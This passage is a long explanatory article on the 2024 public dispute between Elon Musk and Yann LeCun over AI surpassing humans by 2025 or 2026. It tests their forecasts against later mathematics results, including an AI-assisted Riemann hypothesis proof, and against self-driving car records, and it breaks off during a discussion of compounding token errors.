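# Yann LeCun and Elon Musk on AGI by 2025 or 2026: the 2024 dispute and how their predictions turned out

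## What Musk and LeCun said in spring 2024

In spring 2024, Elon Musk and Yann LeCun publicly disagreed about how soon AI would surpass humans. Musk expected AI smarter than any individual person by the end of 2025, or within two years at the latest. LeCun replied that it would not happen in 2025, and that the kind of system most AI companies were building would never reach that level.

Musk was then chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX and the owner of X, formerly Twitter, where much of the argument took place. He had co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and left it in 2018. In 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. LeCun was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook. He had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He has since left Meta and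 co-founded AMI Labs, a company that builds world models, which are learned internal models that predict how a situation will change.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI with broad, human-level ability. Superintelligence means AI whose intellectual ability exceeds that of humans, though people dispute how broadly it must do so. A large language model (LLM) learns to predict text piece by piece, and ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are all built on LLMs. There is no agreed test for AGI or superintelligence. In Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* (April 2024), Blake Richards of McGill University said there is "no widely accepted definition of intelligence or 'smart'". The neuroscientist Konrad Kording proposed a test in which an AI would have to beat people at problems that are new to the world, with no human solutions to similar problems to learn from. Musk and LeCun did not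 settle on a test before they began to argue, so any judgment of their predictions depends heavily on their exact words.

### March: a forecast and a "No"

Musk wrote on X that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" and that by 2029 it would probably be smarter than all of humanity combined. The Tribune dates the post to Wednesday 13 March. According to the Inquirer's article *Elon Musk* (2024), he was responding to a clip from the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience*, on which the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil had said that AI would match any person by 2029 and that people now considered him conservative. Musk's date was four years earlier than Kurzweil's.

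Within a week, LeCun had quoted the post and answered it with a reply that began "No." VCPost's *Elon Musk Says AI Will 'Probably' be Smarter Than 'All Humans Combined'* gives the reply in full. If Musk were right, LeCun wrote, "we would have AI systems that could teach themselves to drive a car" after 20 hours of driving, as a 17-year-old can. Yet nobody had a car that could reliably drive itself without human help, he added, although "we (you)" already had millions of hours of labeled examples to train one on. Labeled data comes with the right answers marked, which should make learning easier. The "(you)" was a dig at Tesla, which had spent years collecting driving footage.

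LeCun was arguing about sample efficiency, or how little practice or data a learner needs to acquire a skill. He thought a system close to surpassing every human should learn an ordinary skill such as driving about as quickly as a teenager does. Existing systems had practiced far more than any teenager and still could not do the job, so he concluded that they were not close. The section on LeCun's rebuttal covers whether driving is a fair test of intelligence.

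LeCun's reply mentioned no year. Business Today's *Godfather of AI shuts down Elon Musk* (2024) reported that LeCun had rejected the idea of AI overtaking humans in the next five years, but the publication inferred the five-year period. Musk's post contained two forecasts, one for 2025 and one for 2029, and LeCun did not specify whether his "No" covered both.

LeCun (2024) also used the comparison with the teenage driver in his slides for a talk at Harvard on 28 March, next to the example of a ten-year-old who learns within minutes to clear the table and load a dishwasher. He wrote that LLMs that generate text one piece at a time "can not approach human-level intelligence", because they are fluent but have only a limited model of the world and a limited capacity to plan and reason. He also wrote that machines would without question surpass humans in every domain one day, and that people should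 welcome this. He and Musk therefore agreed that machines would surpass humans, but disagreed about when and how.

### 8 April: Musk's interview with Nicolai Tangen

Musk gave his fullest account of the forecast to Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund and is one of Tesla's largest shareholders. They spoke live on X on 8 April (Norges Bank Investment Management, *Elon Musk*, 2024). Musk gave two different dates during the conversation, and press reports have tended to cite only one.

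Musk gave the earlier date when Tangen asked him where the AI race stood. He said the amount of computing hardware devoted to AI was growing at least tenfold a year, and perhaps tenfold every six to nine months, with many software breakthroughs on top. From this he guessed that there would be AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (the end of 2025), as transcribed by Marcus in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*.

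Later Tangen asked when "proper AGI" would arrive. Musk said that depended on the definition. If AGI means "smarter than the smartest human", he answered, "it's probably next year, within two years", as quoted in the Reuters report that BusinessLIVE ran as *Musk predicts AI will overtake smartest humans in 2025*. This definition is demanding because a system must beat the best person alive, which is closer to what others call superintelligence. If AGI instead means broad, human-level ability, a system could qualify by matching a typical professional.

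The two thresholds look much the same, since an AI smarter than any one human must also be smarter than the smartest one, but the dates differ. "Within two years", counted strictly from the day of the interview, runs to 8 April 2026. Reuters loosened this to "by 2026", and Windows Central reported a forecast for the end of 2026 while quoting Musk's sentence about the end of 2025. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, kept to the end of 2025 but wrote that Musk expected "large language models" to surpass human intelligence. Musk didn't specify a type of AI in the quoted words, so his forecast would also have come true if another kind of system had done it.

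Musk also made a five-year prediction, in more than one form. In his first answer, he said that the total amount of "sentient compute" would probably exceed all humans in five years. In his later answer, according to the machine transcript in Metacast's *Elon Musk TROLLS Interviewer!!!* (2024), he said that AI would be smarter than all humans working together with the help of computers in about five years. That is a harder target than the one in his March post, which did not include computers on the human side. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about imminent AGI, wrote that he did not understand the five-year prediction and asked what "sentient compute" meant. He offered to bet Musk that his nearer-term prediction would not come true by the end of 2025, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, proposed raising the stake to $10 million.

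Musk named several limits on progress. He said that developers could not buy enough Nvidia chips in 2023, that the constraint was shifting in 2024 to voltage transformers, which step electricity down to a level computers can use, and that within a year or two it would be the supply of electricity itself. Training Grok 2, which he hoped to finish in May, took about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Grok 3 would need 100,000. He also expected a shortage of data. He said all the books ever written provide surprisingly little training text, so developers would have to turn to real-world video, which Tesla had in quantity, or to synthetic data, which computers generate. He presented these as problems for engineers and suppliers to work through, and kept his predicted dates. He did not explain why more hardware should yield an AI that surpasses the smartest human, and LeCun rejected the idea that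 it would.

In PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate*, the investor Yigit Ihlamur said that "Elon is right", and that AI would be smarter than people in more areas, "but not all areas". That might well not meet a strict reading of Musk's definition. In the same article, Flavio Villanustre of LexisNexis Risk Solutions thought that whether AI would surpass human intelligence depended on what one means by intelligence. If it means remembering what one has learned and applying it to new situations, he said, AI was already better than almost everyone. If it requires self-awareness, he thought it highly unlikely within a decade.

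### April: LeCun on dates and on language models

LeCun spoke at a Meta event in London the next day, Tuesday 9 April. He said machines would eventually surpass human intelligence, but it would take a while, and it was "certainly not next year like our friend Elon has said". This was his clearest denial that spring of a particular date, 2025. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI chief* (2024) has the fullest account of his remarks.

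LeCun also objected to the term AGI. "There is no such thing as AGI", he argued, because human intelligence is itself specialised and "nowhere near general". He preferred to speak of human-level AI. The two men were therefore forecasting slightly different events. Musk's standard was the smartest human. LeCun denied that AI would reach even human level by 2025, which is a stronger claim than denying Musk's forecast, because a system could reach human level and still fall short of the smartest human.

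LeCun listed four things that people and animals can do and current AI could not: reason, plan, remember things persistently, and understand the physical world. He attributed the weakness of LLMs to their training on text. He estimated that a person would need around 100,000 years to read what a leading LLM is trained on, but that a four-year-old has already seen 50 times more data than that, mostly through the eyes. Griffin, in *‘Godfather of AI’ explains why today’s artificial intelligence ‘sucks’*, reports the calculation as about 20 megabytes a second over 60,000 waking hours. The hours must be a mistake, because four years contain only about 35,000 in total, but the argument does not depend on the precise figure. LeCun said that most human knowledge is not language, so a system that learns from language alone will lack most of it.

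He concluded from this, without giving a date, that LLMs are useful but are "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the way to human-level intelligence. He said such systems could never reach the human level "unless you change the architecture". He proposed what he called objective-driven AI, which would learn from video and sensors as well as text, build a world model, and use it to work out which actions would achieve a goal that humans had set. LeCun did not specify how much an LLM can change before it counts as a different architecture, which makes this claim harder to test than his claim about 2025.

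### Late May: xAI, science and Musk's conduct

The exchange that drew the most attention came seven weeks later and was mostly about other things. On Monday 27 May, a day after xAI raised $6 billion, Musk invited people to join the company if they believed in its mission of "understanding the universe", which he said required a "maximally rigorous pursuit of the truth". *Elon Musk is recruiting xAI staffers* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes the post. VentureBeat dates the start of the quarrel to 26 May, but the copy of LeCun's reply in Gizmodo (2024) is dated 27 May.

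LeCun parodied the invitation, telling people to join if they could put up with an employer who "claims that what you are working on will be solved next year", and added "no pressure". He wrote that the same employer says the work "will kill everyone and must be stopped or paused", and joked that this would at least mean six months of holiday. He was referring to the 2023 open letter, signed by Musk, that called for a six-month halt to the development of advanced AI. He also wrote that the employer professes to love truth but "spews crazy-ass conspiracy theories on his own social platform". Only the "solved next year" remark concerned timelines, and LeCun offered no new argument for it.

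The rest of the quarrel was about who was a real scientist. Business Today's *‘I very much dislike his vengeful politics’* has the most complete set of quotations. Musk asked what "science" LeCun had done in the past five years. "Over 80 technical papers published since January 2022," LeCun replied. "What about you?" Musk said that this was nothing and that LeCun was going soft, and told him to "Try harder!" When LeCun described himself as a scientist, not a business or product person, Musk said LeCun was "just following orders". They then argued about convolutional neural networks, the image-recognition method that LeCun had helped to introduce in a 1989 paper. Musk said that Tesla no longer used them much, and LeCun wondered how its cars could interpret camera images in real time without them. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and Meta’s AI maestro Yann LeCun almost come to blows* (2024), published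 on 29 May, reports that the exchange ended there for the time being. LeCun told another user that he had been stuck on an eight-hour flight with free wifi and had found the exchange "pretty entertaining", according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk just spent a chunk of his Memorial Day weekend* (2024).

When another user asked LeCun what he had against Musk, LeCun answered that he liked Musk's cars, rockets, solar panels and satellite network, but disliked "his vengeful politics, his conspiracy theories, and his hype". He expanded on this in a long post on 2 June. He wrote that he owned two Teslas, and Benzinga (2024) quotes him as also liking Musk's positions on open source and patents. But he accused Musk of telling the public "blatantly false predictions". *Meta’s AI Chief Is in the Middle of a Public Clash* (Shibu, 2024) reproduces his list, which begins with "AGI next year". The accusation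 left out Musk's caveats, since Musk had called his date a guess, hedged it with "probably" and allowed up to two years. It was also premature, because the end of 2025 was still eighteen months away, so the forecast could be unreasonable but not yet false.

### The claims that events can test

In these exchanges, LeCun explicitly ruled out only "next year", which in April 2024 meant 2025. His phrase "not just around the corner" suggests he would also have ruled out 2026, but it gives no date. An AI that met Musk's standard in early 2026 would therefore have confirmed Musk's "within two years" without contradicting LeCun's "certainly not next year".

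Musk's claims were these:

- AI would probably be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025.
- AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive within two years of 8 April 2024. The strict deadline is 8 April 2026, and the loosest reading in the press is the end of 2026.
- By 2029 AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined.

LeCun's were these:

- AI would not reach the human level in 2025.
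- LLMs would never reach it without a change of architecture.
- If AI were about to surpass every human, it would already be able to teach itself to drive in about 20 hours of practice. In March 2024 it could not, and reliable, fully autonomous driving did not exist.

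## Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human, tested against events

Musk's forecast missed both of the dates he gave. Nothing AI had done by the end of 2025, or by 8 April 2026, showed it to be smarter than the smartest human. Some press reports gave a later deadline, the end of 2026, which was still 25 days away on 6 December 2026. By that day, AI had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, and Musk had declared that superintelligence was here. Whether he was right depends on what "smarter than the smartest human" means.

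A narrow reading of Musk's forecast requires AI only to beat the best people at some hard intellectual tasks. A broader reading requires it to beat them at all the work a person can do on a computer. That is close to Musk's 2025 definition of AGI, an AI "capable of doing anything a human with a computer can do", as Landymore noted in *OpenAI Researcher Mocks Elon Musk’s AGI Claim to His Face*. The strictest reading covers every mental task, including learning physical skills such as driving.

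The computer-work reading fits Musk's words best. He offered the phrase as a definition of AGI, and the G stands for "general", so an AI that excelled in only one subject would not qualify. The strictest reading probably requires more than Musk meant, because people do not usually call someone smart for being good with their hands. The narrow reading requires too little unless the tasks are open-ended. If chess counted, AI would have met the standard in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. In the table, the narrow reading therefore covers only work such as research, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

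| What AI must do better than the best people | End of 2025 | 8 April 2026 | End of 2026, as of 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some hard, open-ended intellectual tasks | No clear case | No clear case | Yes, in mathematics |
| All work done on a computer | No | No | Not yet |
| Every mental task, including learning physical skills | No | No | Not yet |

### What AI could do at the end of 2025 and in April 2026

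Mathematics is the best place to look for an early success because AI later did the most to surpass people there. From late 2025 to early 2026, a Quanta Magazine journalist reported on AI's effect on mathematical research. The journalist had found language models unreliable and expected a few niche uses. The findings surprised the journalist, but "fundamental change had not yet arrived".

On 20 May 2026, six weeks after Musk's two years ran out, OpenAI announced that an LLM had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this the first time an LLM had resolved even a "somewhat famous" problem.

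The best candidate for superhuman ability in April 2026 was in computer security. That month Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing what it called a leap in hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A jump over earlier models also does not show that a model surpasses the best human hackers.

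In autumn 2025, a few months before the first deadline, Musk himself still spoke of AGI as something to come, from a model that did not yet exist. He put the chance that xAI's next model, Grok 5, would achieve AGI at 10 percent "and rising". Shortly afterwards he wrote that it "will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI", according to Landymore.

At the end of January 2026, Musk came closer to claiming success. Fortune (2026) reported that he described Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as "just the very early stages of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control and begins to improve itself. But on 9 April, a day after the two years ran out, the headline of 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk Says AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence* (2026) still presented this as a prediction. In June, NDTV reported that he expected AI smarter than humans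 within one to two years. If that report is accurate, he did not think it had happened by April.

In September, Marcus (2026), who had offered to bet against Musk's 2024 forecast, quoted it at length in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* and added, "Didn't come true". He had new reason to bring it up because Musk had just predicted that AI would be superhuman at "anything digital" by the end of 2027. Marcus's verdict is right for both dates in Musk's interview, on every reading in the table.

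### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Musk's end-of-2026 date is harder to dismiss, because AI's record in mathematics changed so much in the second half of that year. As late as August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the Riemann hypothesis as no closer to a solution than a week before. A research version of Claude had made progress on a related question about prime numbers, but not on the hypothesis itself.

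On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It specifies where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, which gives mathematicians the best possible bound on the error in their estimates of how many primes there are up to a given size.

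*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge describes who did what in the proof. Mathematicians already had proofs of a similar statement for function fields, which are number systems that behave like the whole numbers in some ways but are easier to work with. One of them, by Stepanov, relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times an expression vanishes at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, a difficulty Alpöge compares to differentiating a whole number.

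He had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the part of the real problem that resembled that setting. Claude then came up with one step after another that astonished him. His example is a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates multiplicity. Claude proposed a chain of length √X for a sum of length X. The letter's timeline runs about six weeks, from an OpenAI announcement about a related tool on 6 October to a proof of the generalized hypothesis on 16 November.

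The proof was too long for anyone to read. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only computer code, about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Within a week, Luke Sernau and collaborators produced a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

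A computer check could still mislead if the code proved a slightly different statement or the checking program had a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled out both. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the Mathlib statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) listed 175,187 modules, all of which compiled, and found that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. The communities certified the proof as correct on 21 November, a day after its release.

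The Riemann proof was the largest of many results. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result that needs no outside force, also reached with a great deal of help from AI. Between those two announcements, in October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, 706 of them significant by Williams's count.

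Williams calls this period "the craziest six months in math history". It began with the Erdős result in May and ended exactly six months later with the Riemann proof. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

Few people had expected this. Williams writes that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might arrive in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had given a 10 percent chance that another of the seven Millennium problems, which carry million-dollar prizes, would be solved by the end of the year. So although Musk's dates were too early, many experts had underestimated what AI could do in mathematics.

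### How much of the Riemann proof was Claude's?

Two days after the release, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. His main reason was that Claude had needed extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician who was also an expert in AI. He argued that AGI would not have needed the mathematician, while current AI, as far as he could tell, could not have done it alone.

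Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He was in the best position to know, although he works for the company that makes Claude. His account suggests that Claude was better than he was at carrying out the plan once he had found the right place to start, but it does not show that Claude could have found that place by itself. Choosing a promising approach is a large part of what makes a great mathematician, and Alpöge did much of the choosing on this problem.

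Still, the need for a guide is weaker evidence against Claude than Marcus suggests. A person can be smarter than a colleague and still benefit from the colleague's ideas. Nobody had managed the proof without Claude either. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft without AI, but by his own account it was far from ready. Other AI results needed much less help. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta, whose report Torres summarizes, contrasted Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's October release, which he put at 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Someone still had to choose those problems, but the AI didn't need to be guided through them.

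The Navier–Stokes result may reflect speed and numbers as much as intelligence. If 10,000 agents worked for all 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours between them, or about a century of nonstop work for one agent. Musk's forecast set no limit on how many copies of an AI could work together, so the result counts in its favor, but it doesn't allow a like-for-like comparison with one mathematician. How much the agents owed to people is also disputed. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

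Marcus also doubts that such results generalize far. He argues that in mathematics a computer can check whether an answer is right, and Claude could draw on Mathlib, which hundreds of people had spent years building, while medicine and business have nothing like it. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory, an amazing feat that did not carry over to much else. He also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques. Alpöge's letter, however, describes one of the two starting ideas as "new and shocking".

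The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, starts from a similar premise but reaches a more alarming conclusion. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he argued that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He and Marcus therefore disagree mainly about how much valuable work is easy to test. But even Yudkowsky compared the proof to uranium enriched to 15 percent, well short of the 90 percent that a weapon needs.

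This evidence satisfies the narrow reading, because by late 2026 AI could solve open problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, sometimes with little guidance. It doesn't settle the broader readings, which depend on what AI can do outside mathematics.

### What AI still did poorly

In September, Marcus wrote that models still made things up, which smart people can usually avoid, and could not write novels or articles worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. At the end of 2024, he had proposed ten challenges for AI to Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Ordinary people could meet some of them, and only exceptional people could meet others. AI had met "approximately zero" of the ten.

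Marcus was judging challenges he had set himself, and his tally may be out of date because it predates the results of October and November. Winning a Pulitzer is a fair test of Musk's forecast, even though nearly all people would fail it, because an AI that is better than the best person at everything done on a computer must write better than the best novelist and prove more than the best mathematician.

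Some of the people most impressed by the Riemann proof also described gaps in AI's abilities. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "superintelligence is arriving". He said the remaining obstacles were "no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). These obstacles are substantial, because know-how and experimentation are much of what professionals are paid for. VentureBeat concluded that human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to make sense of the results. Williams raised the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast, but he did not report a test of this.

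Physical skills lagged much further behind. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whom Marcus consulted in September, said that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1 percent as productive as a person. Productivity also depends on a robot's hands and motors, so the figure is an imperfect measure of intelligence. Still, if an AI could learn any physical skill as well as people do, robots would probably be more productive than that.

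### "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived"

On 22 November, two days after the Riemann proof, Musk wrote on X that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", and added, "Welcome to the Singularity." He was replying to the science presenter Liv Boeree, according to *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a forum repost of an article from the news outlet Ticker. The Israeli news site Walla also reported the declaration, as part of the uproar over the proof, in *הסופר-אינטליגנציה כבר כאן* ("Superintelligence is already here").

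Musk gave no test in the post, and he used such terms loosely that day, also writing "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed safety improvement in Tesla's driving software. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes another post, in which he said that a SpaceX landing had not used AI, "but we will be using a lot of SI in the future", where SI stands for superintelligence. The declaration is also hard to reconcile with his prediction, less than three months earlier, that AI would need until the end of 2027 to become superhuman at everything digital. He may have changed his mind after the Riemann proof. If he did not, the two statements are consistent only if superintelligence can arrive before AI is better than people at all computer work, and in that case its arrival would not fulfil the most favourable reading of the 2024 forecast.

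Musk's rivals built the systems behind the leading results. Anthropic makes Claude, and OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. Musk had conceded in July that Anthropic was "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*. Who built the systems doesn't affect whether his 2024 forecast came true, because he did not say which company would get there first, but it does count against his later prediction about Grok 5.

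According to EconoTimes' *Musk Sets Riemann Hypothesis Proof as AI Superintelligence Test*, dated 7 December, Musk said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show AI doing something beyond current human ability and would meet his definition of superintelligence. The article wrongly calls the hypothesis unresolved, though the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof 16 days earlier. It does not date Musk's remark or quote it in full, but it places the remark after Alpöge's release.

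If that order is right, Musk chose the test when he already knew the result, so the result is no evidence that he forecast well. Yudkowsky says people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other challenge, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so the test was not arbitrary. But Musk's April 2024 definition did not mention any theorem.

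## LeCun's rebuttal, tested against events

LeCun correctly predicted that AI would not reach even human level in 2025. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, he defines human-level AI as systems with "all the capabilities of humans", perhaps better in some domains. No system had all of those capabilities at the end of 2025, and none came close in physical work.

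LeCun gave two reasons for his forecast: AI could not learn to drive the way a teenager does, and LLMs were the wrong kind of system. These reasons could be poor even if the forecast was correct.

### The argument from driving

LeCun's reply to Musk in March 2024 amounts to a short deduction:

- An AI smarter than any human could learn to drive in about 20 hours, as a 17-year-old does.
- No AI can learn to drive in about 20 hours.
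- Therefore, no AI is smarter than any human.

The conclusion follows, but it is about the present, and Musk was forecasting the following year. To rule out 2025, LeCun also had to assume that nobody would close the gap in the next 21 months. He had some grounds for that, because he had been making the same comparison for two years. In February 2022, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* compared the teenager's 20 hours with the millions or billions of pieces of labeled data that the best autonomous driving systems needed. The gap was still there in February 2026, when he told a summit in India that "we're missing something big", as Finviz (2026) reported.

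An AI smarter than any human might not have to learn so fast. The comparison measures how much practice a learner needs, not how well it eventually drives. A teenager is still a novice after 20 hours of practice, and a machine that needs a million hours may end up driving more safely than most people.

The 20 hours also leave out nearly everything the teenager already knows. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, LeCun says a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. At that rate, a 17-year-old has had 68,000 hours to learn how objects move and what a child beside a road might do next, and the driving lessons add about 0.03 percent to that total.

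LeCun agrees that the teenager has a head start and thinks it supports his argument. In the same interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he said that small children learn about gravity, inertia and other people's intentions mostly by watching, and "that's what we're missing from current AI systems". In his view, the teenager learns faster than AI because the teenager has a good world model and AI does not.

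This answer supports LeCun's diagnosis but weakens his test. If quick learning depends on the right earlier experience, a machine without it could fail the test however intelligent it is in other ways. A brilliant mathematician who has been blind from birth could not learn to drive in 20 hours either. LeCun's premise holds only if "smarter than any human" covers every mental task, including learning physical skills, and not just intellectual work.

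LeCun has a better reply, that machines have also had a head start. *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) quotes him as saying at the India summit that, with millions of hours of recordings of people driving, "we should be able to train an AI system to just imitate that", and that this had not happened. His claim can be checked against what self-driving cars were doing by the end of the year.

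### Self-driving cars in late 2026

Alphabet's Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 2 September, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By 20 October, Herger counted 15 metropolitan areas (2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). The company had about 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In California, its cars gave about 51,000 driverless rides a day in September, according to the regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

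Waymo compares its crashes with those of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Over more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, it reports 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. The second figure is based on few crashes, since Waymo reports a difference of 55, which implies that its own cars had about three. These are the company's figures, but Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind an earlier set, with similar results, had passed peer review.

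Remote staff still help Waymo's cars. They assisted its Californian vehicles 161,824 times between July and September, or about once every 200 miles. Waymo also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. But Hubbard's figures show that collisions fell from 291 in the previous quarter to 201 in this one, even though the cars drove 18 percent farther.

Tesla's service is newer and much smaller. It began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by Brad Munchen, who is critical of the company. The change was gradual, and in August *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) said only that the Austin fleet appeared to be fully autonomous. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026)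 reports that the service passed a million unsupervised miles by 3 September, and Motorhead puts the total at nearly two million by the end of that month.

In July Tesla's AI chief claimed "zero notable incidents" in the first 380,000 of those miles, as Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. That claim depends heavily on what counts as "notable". In the federal crash reports that Motorhead analyzed, driverless Teslas had about three crashes a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September. One of the later crashes put someone in hospital. Loynds (2026) reported in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Tesla's new Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service. Overall, Tesla had about 12 driverless crashes per million miles, compared with the 6 that Waymo reported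 in California. However, the two sets of reports follow different rules, and two million miles is a small sample.

Tesla's remote staff also sometimes drive its cars, which Waymo's apparently do not. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not go on by itself. There is no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and its competitor Zoox. Engineers distinguish between advising a car remotely and driving it. Musk later defined AGI as AI that could do "anything a human with a computer can do". Tesla's operators drive by computer, so such an AI would arguably have to drive too.

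Neither company has reached level 5, which means driving anywhere a person could, in all conditions and with no human backup. Waymo's cars are at level 4, which means they do all the driving, including coming to a safe stop when something goes wrong, but only within set limits. Quartz notes that they stay on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. In an October 2024 lecture, LeCun said that existing autonomous vehicles "cheat" (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). He may have been referring partly to these maps, though a car can't use a map to predict what a cyclist in front of it will do.

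LeCun's 2024 complaint that nobody had reliable, fully autonomous driving is out of date for the areas Waymo serves, but still true of level 5. His remark about imitation is also somewhat weaker now, because Tesla trains its software largely on recordings of human drivers and runs cars with nobody inside to supervise them. But Tesla's crash record and use of remote drivers leave the question open.

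LeCun is still right about sample efficiency. No company has shown a car that learns to drive from 20 hours of practice, or 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Engineers achieved reliable driving with other methods and far more data than a teenager sees.

But sample efficiency turned out to be a poor guide to how close AI was to surpassing people at intellectual work. In November 2026 Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, when still no AI could learn to drive with as little practice as a 17-year-old. LeCun had given the explanation in 2024, when he reminded Fridman of Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, are easy for computers, while some that are easy for people, such as picking up an object, are hard for computers. If the paradox holds, a machine's failure at driving is weak evidence about how well it will do at mathematics. The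 driving test refutes the claim that AI can match people at everything, but it can't show how long AI will take to overtake them at intellectual work, which is what Musk was mostly talking about.

### Do errors compound?

LeCun's best-known technical argument against LLMs, which he made to Fridman, is that every token they write has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. LLMs write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.

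If that chance is *p* for each token, independent of the others, and one such error makes the whole answer wrong, then the tokens' chances of being right multiply, and an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1−*p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens only about 0.0045 percent of the time. A more accurate model only delays the decline. If *p* is 0.0001, the chance falls to about 37 percent at 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000.

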